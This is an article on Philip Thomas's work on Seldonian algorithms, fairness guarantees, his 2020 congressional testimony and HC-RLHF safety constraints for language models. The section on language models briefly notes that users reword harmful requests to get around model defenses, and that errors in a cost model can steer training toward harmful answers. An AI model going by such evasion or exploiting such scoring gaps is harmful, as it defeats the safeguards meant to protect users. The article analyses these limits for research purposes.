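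Over 250 trials, only the Seldonian and quasi-Seldonian algorithms reliably satisfied all five, without much loss of accuracy. The comparison methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each violated at least one, but they always returned a classifier, while the Seldonian algorithms returned NSF when they had too little data. Neither of the comparison methods offers a probabilistic guarantee for new data, so the comparison mostly shows that the guarantee makes a practical difference.

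The third experiment returned to RL and medicine. People with type 1 diabetes inject insulin before meals, and a bolus calculator works out the dose. Too little insulin leaves blood sugar high, and too much can push it low enough to cause confusion, coma or death. The policy is the rule for calculating the dose, and each trajectory is one day in a detailed simulator of human metabolism. Thomas and his coauthors defined undesirable behavior as more low blood sugar than under the current policy. In principle, a doctor could supply such a definition by marking the days on which blood sugar fell too low, without knowing which calculator settings cause it.

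For comparison, they ran a nearly identical algorithm without the safety constraint. Its reward already penalized low blood sugar, but it often proposed policies that made it more common, partly because it picked the policy with the best estimated performance. The Seldonian algorithm never proposed such a policy in 200 trials, which suggests a true rate below about 1.5 percent in this simulator. It found improvements with one to five months of data, while the preprint's version had needed three to six.

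The simulation supports using a separate constraint, but it tested the algorithm only against the same algorithm without its safeguard, so it shows little about how the method compares with doctors' current dosing methods. The authors did not intend either algorithm for clinical use, and Stanford News reported that the group wasn't ready to test its algorithm on real people.

### Limits and a rival approach

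The framework leaves the definition of harm to the user. Thomas and colleagues state that it does not give machines moral values or prevent harm that the user never thought of. Even a careful user may want conflicting things. In the hiring example, no prediction rule can make both the average predictions and the average errors similar for the two groups, because their true averages differ. An algorithm asked for both should return NSF, and the user then has to decide which matters more.

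The stationarity assumption from the dissertation also remains, and for fairness limits it includes the makeup of the population. Suppose a grade predictor treats men and women alike on average, but only because it favors women in one region and men in another. If more students start coming from one of the regions, the predictor will favor one sex on average. Giguere, Thomas and others took up this problem in 2022. *A Survey on Preserving Fairness Guarantees in Changing Environments* (2022) describes their method, in which the user gives the proportion of each group in the new population, or a range for it. The safety test then computes its bound for that population and returns no model if the bound is too high. The method works when a census or an admissions office can supply the proportions, but it does not cover changes in how the members of each group behave.

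Corrupted training data can weaken the guarantee as well, a risk that Ozisik and Thomas analyzed in 2020.

*Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) pursues a similar goal by a different method. It starts with a policy known to be safe and a new policy optimized for performance. It then limits how many times more likely the system can be to take an action than the safe policy would be. Raising this limit moves the system's behavior from close to the safe policy to close to the new one. The method uses data from the safe policy to determine how high the limit can go before expected harm exceeds a level the user has chosen. To enforce the limit, the system draws actions from one of the two policies and rejects some of them.

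Prinster and colleagues point out two differences between their method, conformal policy control, and Seldonian algorithms. Their method guarantees that expected harm stays below a chosen level, but a particular deployed policy may exceed it. A Seldonian algorithm limits the probability that this happens, which protects better against bad cases but is more conservative. The second difference, which they consider more important, is that a Seldonian algorithm certifies the solutions it returns but cannot regulate a model that someone else has trained. Conformal policy control can restrict such a model, even an unsafe one, until the risk is acceptable, but it needs a safe policy to start from. It too assumes that the environment stays the same.

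A safety test can be useful for models trained by any method, because it does not depend on how they were produced. In *Seldonian Reinforcement Learning for Ad Hoc Teamwork*, Zorzi, Castellini and colleagues (2025) apply one to agents that must work with unfamiliar partners, such as a warehouse robot among machines from other manufacturers. They start with a set of ℓ already trained policies and test each one on recorded data. Each test is allowed an error probability of δ/ℓ, which keeps the total within δ. They estimate each policy's performance with the doubly robust method, using a model that includes the partners' likely actions. The algorithm returns the best policy that passes. If none passes, it returns no solution, since it has no way to make a failing policy safer.

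## Professor at UMass Amherst since 2017: laboratory, testimony to Congress and language models

Thomas returned to UMass Amherst as an assistant professor in 2017 and began directing the Autonomous Learning Laboratory (ALL) that year. He was still an assistant professor when he won a teaching award from the college in 2021, according to UMass Amherst's *Thomas Wins 2021 College of Information and Computer Sciences Outstanding Teacher Award*. By 2024 he was an associate professor, and he says he became director of the doctoral program that fall.

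### The laboratory and its graduates

Thomas runs the laboratory with Bruno Castro da Silva. Scott Niekum, another former Barto student, leads a neighboring group on safe robots and learning systems. Thomas became an associate professor with tenure in April 2023, according to UMass Amherst's *Board of Trustees Awards Faculty Members Tenure*. In August 2024 the university hosted the first Reinforcement Learning Conference, with more than 500 participants.

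UMass Amherst lists the Army, the National Science Foundation (NSF), the Armstrong Award and Adobe Research among Thomas's funders. The NSF grant comes from a program for formal methods, which use mathematical proof to show that software does what it should. In 2022 Thomas and three co-authors published a computer-checked proof that off-policy evaluation is sound. Such checking is useful for methods valued mainly for their guarantees, because proofs on paper can contain mistakes. Thomas has posted corrections to three of his own papers on bounds and safe improvement.

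The Autonomous Learning Laboratory lists six people who completed doctorates under Thomas: Francisco Garcia (2019), Stephen Giguere (2021), Yash Chandak and Scott Jordan (2022), Chris Nota (2023) and James Kostas (2025). Giguere worked on fairness guarantees and Kostas on coagent networks.

Besides his work on changing environments, Chandak was the first author of *Universal Off-Policy Evaluation* (2021), which extended the methods of Thomas's dissertation and won a best paper award at a conference the following year. The dissertation's bounds cover only a policy's average return, and a treatment with a good average can still go badly for a tenth of the patients. Chandak and his co-authors reweighted old data to estimate the whole distribution of returns under a new policy, which let them calculate and bound the variance or the result for the worst-off tenth.

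In *Is the Policy Gradient a Gradient?* (2020), Nota and Thomas proved that most policy gradient algorithms, which leave a discount factor out of the formula, use an update that is not the gradient of any function. The usual argument for why such algorithms improve therefore does not apply to them. Jordan studied how to compare algorithms and argued that researchers should count the difficulty of finding good settings as part of an algorithm's performance, because a method that works only after long tuning is of little use on a new problem.

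Thomas worked repeatedly with several collaborators in these years. Yuriy Brun brought software engineering to the fairness work. Martha White worked with Thomas and Chandak on changing environments, and with Thomas and Jordan on benchmarks. Thomas and Erik Learned-Miller looked for tighter bounds on averages from small samples. The tightness of these bounds determines how often a Seldonian algorithm has to return No Solution Found (NSF).

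### The testimony of February 2020

On February 12, 2020, three months after the *Science* paper appeared, Thomas testified at a hearing on bias in lending held by the House Committee on Financial Services' Task Force on Artificial Intelligence. Federal law already barred lenders from discriminating by race, sex, age and several other characteristics. But regulators could find it hard to apply laws that Congress had written without AI in mind, according to the committee's staff memo, *Equitable Algorithms* (2020).

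In his written *Testimony to the House Committee on Financial Services* (2020), Thomas used the *Science* paper's grade predictions as his example. His group had also worked with loan applications, but that study used contextual bandits, in which a system makes one decision about each case and then learns only how good the result was. He thought the extra complexity would not help the discussion. In the committee's transcript of the hearing, *Equitable Algorithms* (2021), Representative Denver Riggleman mistakes the bandits for faulty pieces of data and asks for a list of them, and Thomas explains that the name comes from slot machines.

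He mainly argued that two sensible definitions of fairness can be incompatible. As in the preprint's hiring example, a system cannot equalize both the average predictions and the average errors for two groups whose actual averages differ. Suppose that women go on to average 3.1 and men 2.9. If a system predicts 3.0 on average for both groups, its predictions are 0.1 too low for women and 0.1 too high for men. To have no average error for either group, it must predict 0.2 points more for women. A human admissions officer would also have to choose between the two definitions.

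Researchers have proposed more than twenty definitions of fairness, and many of them conflict in this way. Thomas thought that regulators and social scientists should probably choose among them, with machine learning researchers advising on which definitions can be satisfied at the same time, what unexpected behavior each might produce and how much each would affect profits. He told Representative Trey Hollingsworth that picking one definition means accepting that behavior that is unfair under another "is necessarily okay." He also thought an official definition would protect companies, since a lender that satisfies one reasonable definition may still be accused of unfairness under another.

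Another witness, Rayid Ghani of Carnegie Mellon University, argued that one official definition may not be enough because the same prediction calls for different standards depending on its use. When an algorithm predicts that someone may commit a crime, false alarms are the worse mistake if the police respond with an arrest, but missing people who need help is worse if a mental health team responds. Ghani wanted the affected communities to have a say in the standards.

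### Regulating the process

Thomas wrote that nobody can be sure a system is fair, because the data used to check it may not resemble the people it will later judge. More data make a close resemblance more likely but never certain, so a law that requires guaranteed fairness may be impossible to satisfy. His most distinctive proposal was that regulators might instead control the process, by requiring companies to use algorithms that are fair with high probability and to have ways of quickly finding and fixing the unfair behavior that will sometimes occur.

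He left this proposal out of his spoken statement, and nobody debated it at the hearing. He did mention the limit behind it when the chairman, Bill Foster, asked whether programmers could build the prohibitions of the Equal Credit Opportunity Act into an algorithm. Thomas answered that they could for most definitions of fairness, but often only with high probability.

By contrast, Ghani wanted regulators to extend their rules to AI-assisted decisions. He said they typically control the inputs to a decision and sometimes the process, but rarely the outcomes. Michael Kearns of the University of Pennsylvania likewise wanted regulators to test what models do. He argued that banning the use of race achieves little because a ZIP code reveals much of the same information. He thought it better to let a model use any input and to limit, for example, the difference between groups in how often it rejects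 people who would have repaid a loan.

The disagreement is fairly small. Thomas objected to demanding certainty about outcomes, but his own plan to find and repair unfair behavior depends on measuring them. An audit also works from a sample, so it has the same uncertainty. The practical difference is who bears the loss when an algorithm fails. If 200 lenders each used an algorithm with a 5 percent chance of being unfair, about ten would have an unfair system even though all 200 had followed the rules. Makada Henry-Nickie of the Brookings Institution wanted agencies to hold companies accountable regardless of intent and to compensate the people harmed. Under a rule that covered only the process, customers of those ten lenders would have no claim to compensation. Thomas asked how a regulator could tell an unavoidable failure from a misuse of machine learning, but he did not answer the question.

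Foster also asked whether regulators could test an algorithm without seeing its code. Thomas said this depends on the definition. An outside test is enough for a limit on error rates, but if the rule forbids the use of race, regulators may have to look inside, because the algorithm could be using other features as a substitute. Kearns agreed that outside testing can reveal a lot but warned against looking at the model alone. Some studies had found that women saw fewer of Google's advertisements for science and technology because other advertisers outbid the science and technology companies for female viewers, not because of the machine learning model.

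Thomas was fairly optimistic, saying that machine learning was reaching the point where companies could use it responsibly in hiring and lending, although no single algorithm would remove bias. Ghani told the task force that nobody currently had the training or certification to guarantee an unbiased algorithm. Bari Williams, a technology lawyer, would look first at the people who choose the data and the goal. Thomas's view is compatible with theirs if responsible use includes the work done around the algorithm, and he did say that fairness may require attention at every stage, from collecting data to monitoring the finished system.

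Thomas also asked whether rules that seem fair now might deepen inequality later, and how rules should treat a system that becomes unfair because the population changes. His group worked on both questions. *Enforcing Delayed-Impact Fairness Guarantees* (2022), by Aline Weber, Blossom Metevier, Thomas and others, applies the safety test to the later effects of a decision, such as how a loan affects the borrower's finances. Giguere's 2022 method covers some changes in the population.

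The laboratory then tried to make the approach easier for others to use. In 2023, Austin Hoag, Kostas, da Silva, Thomas and Brun presented the Seldonian Toolkit at a software engineering conference. Developers can use it to build systems with safety and fairness guarantees without programming the safety test themselves.

### Language models

A formula can define unfair behavior by a grade predictor but cannot identify a harmful answer from a chatbot, so a safety test for chatbots needs another measure of harm. In *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*, Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) used a measure learned from human judgments. Thomas and Niekum jointly supervised the work.

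Developers commonly adjust language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). People compare pairs of answers to the same prompt, a second model learns to give the preferred answers higher scores, and RL then trains the language model to earn high scores. A single score has to cover both helpfulness and harmlessness, which can conflict, most obviously when a user wants help with something dangerous. In 2023 Dai and colleagues separated the two in a method called Safe RLHF. It aims to maximize helpfulness while keeping average harm below a limit, but does not guarantee that the finished model will meet that limit.

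Chittepu and colleagues added that guarantee in a method they call HC-RLHF, for "high-confidence."

1. They train a reward model on judgments about which answer is more helpful, and a cost model on judgments about which is more harmful. If the cost model gives two answers the scores C₁ and C₂, it predicts that people will call the first one more harmful with probability 1 / (1 + e^−(C₁ − C₂)). A difference of 1 means about 73 percent.
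2. They set aside some of the prompts for the final test.
3. On the remaining prompts they train the language model to earn a high reward without drifting too far from its starting point, subject to the condition

   average cost + K × (standard deviation of cost) ≤ τ,

   where τ is the user's limit.
4. The finished model answers the held-back prompts and takes the safety test: a t-test must put the upper bound on the average cost of its answers at or below τ. If it fails, the developer can go back to the original model.

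The condition in step 3 is deliberately pessimistic, because repeated checks on the same prompts make a model look safer than it is. K is therefore set to more than twice the margin in the final test, which makes the model more likely to pass. The algorithm also adjusts the weight of the cost condition during training, so the user does not have to guess it.

The team tested the method on Qwen2-1.5B, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama3.2-3B, which have between 1.5 and about 3 billion parameters and are small compared with commercial chatbots. They trained each model with both methods, using the same reward and cost models. When both methods gave answers that the cost model considered safe, the reward model preferred the HC-RLHF answer 70 percent of the time for Llama and 92 percent for Qwen2.5. Those figures come from the same scoring models that guided the training, so the comparisons judged by GPT-4,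 a separate language model, are more informative. For Llama they were:

| Test | HC-RLHF better | Tie | Safe RLHF better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness, 100 new prompts | 55% | 15% | 30% |
| Harmlessness, 100 new prompts | 46% | 25% | 29% |
| Prompts on crime, privacy, insults and other safety topics | 28% | 55% | 17% |

The gain in helpfulness is convincing, but the evidence on safety is weaker. The percentages in the last row correspond to 23 wins and 14 losses on 83 prompts, and two equally good models would produce a gap at least that large nearly one time in five.

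To check the guarantee, the authors ran the method 30 times on the smallest model with a permitted failure rate of 10 percent. It never returned a model that was unsafe by the cost model's scores. If the trials were independent, an algorithm that failed 10 percent of the time would have about a 4 percent chance of doing this. However, every candidate passed the safety test, so the experiment does not show how well the test stops a bad model. In another experiment, on Llama, they tested five progressively tighter limits from 0 to −12. HC-RLHF met all five, while Safe RLHF broke the limits of −9 and −12, but they ran each setting only once.

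### What the guarantee measures

The guarantee applies to the cost model's average score, which can differ from actual harm. If the cost model wrongly gives low scores to some kind of harmful answer, training can push the language model toward those answers. The safety test would miss this error because it uses the same cost model. Having people rate the test answers would catch such errors, but they would have to rate thousands of answers for every candidate.

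The scale also has no natural zero. A cost model trained only on comparisons learns the differences between answers' scores, so adding 5 to every score would leave its predictions unchanged but move many answers from the safe side of 0 to the harmful side. Safe RLHF reduces this problem with extra training terms that raise the scores of harmful answers and lower those of harmless ones. Chittepu and colleagues left these terms out, so a limit of 0 or −9 does not correspond to a fixed level of harm. Someone would have to check what kinds of answers fall on either side of it.

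Because the limit applies to an average, many harmless answers can also offset a few very harmful ones. Finally, the proof assumes that users will send the same mix of prompts as in the test, but the authors acknowledge that people may reword harmful requests to get around a model's defenses. This is a harder form of the stationarity problem from Thomas's dissertation, since hospital patients do not change their behavior to defeat a dosing policy.

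### Recent statements and interests

In a UMass Amherst article in June 2025, after Barto and Sutton received the Turing Award, Thomas described how RL had moved into practical use over the previous decade. He hoped it would improve medical treatment, efficiency and fairness, but said that algorithms had often failed to be safe and fair. One example in the article is a program that courts used to predict reoffending, which ProPublica found wrongly labeled Black defendants as future offenders at almost twice the rate of white defendants. Niekum, who appears in the same article, signed a 2023 statement calling the risk of extinction from AI a global priority. Thomas's comments in the article are about how particular systems behave and what RL could achieve.

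He has continued to work on medical problems. In 2024 he, Kartik Choudhary and Dhawal Gupta published ICU-Sepsis, a simulated treatment problem built from real hospital records. Researchers can use it to compare RL algorithms without involving patients.

Thomas is also interested in the intersection of RL and the philosophy of mind, and he advertised for a doctoral student to explore it starting in fall 2025. None of the papers he lists through 2024 are on that subject, though his work on coagent networks had already taken up Barto's old idea that a nerve cell might seek rewards of its own.
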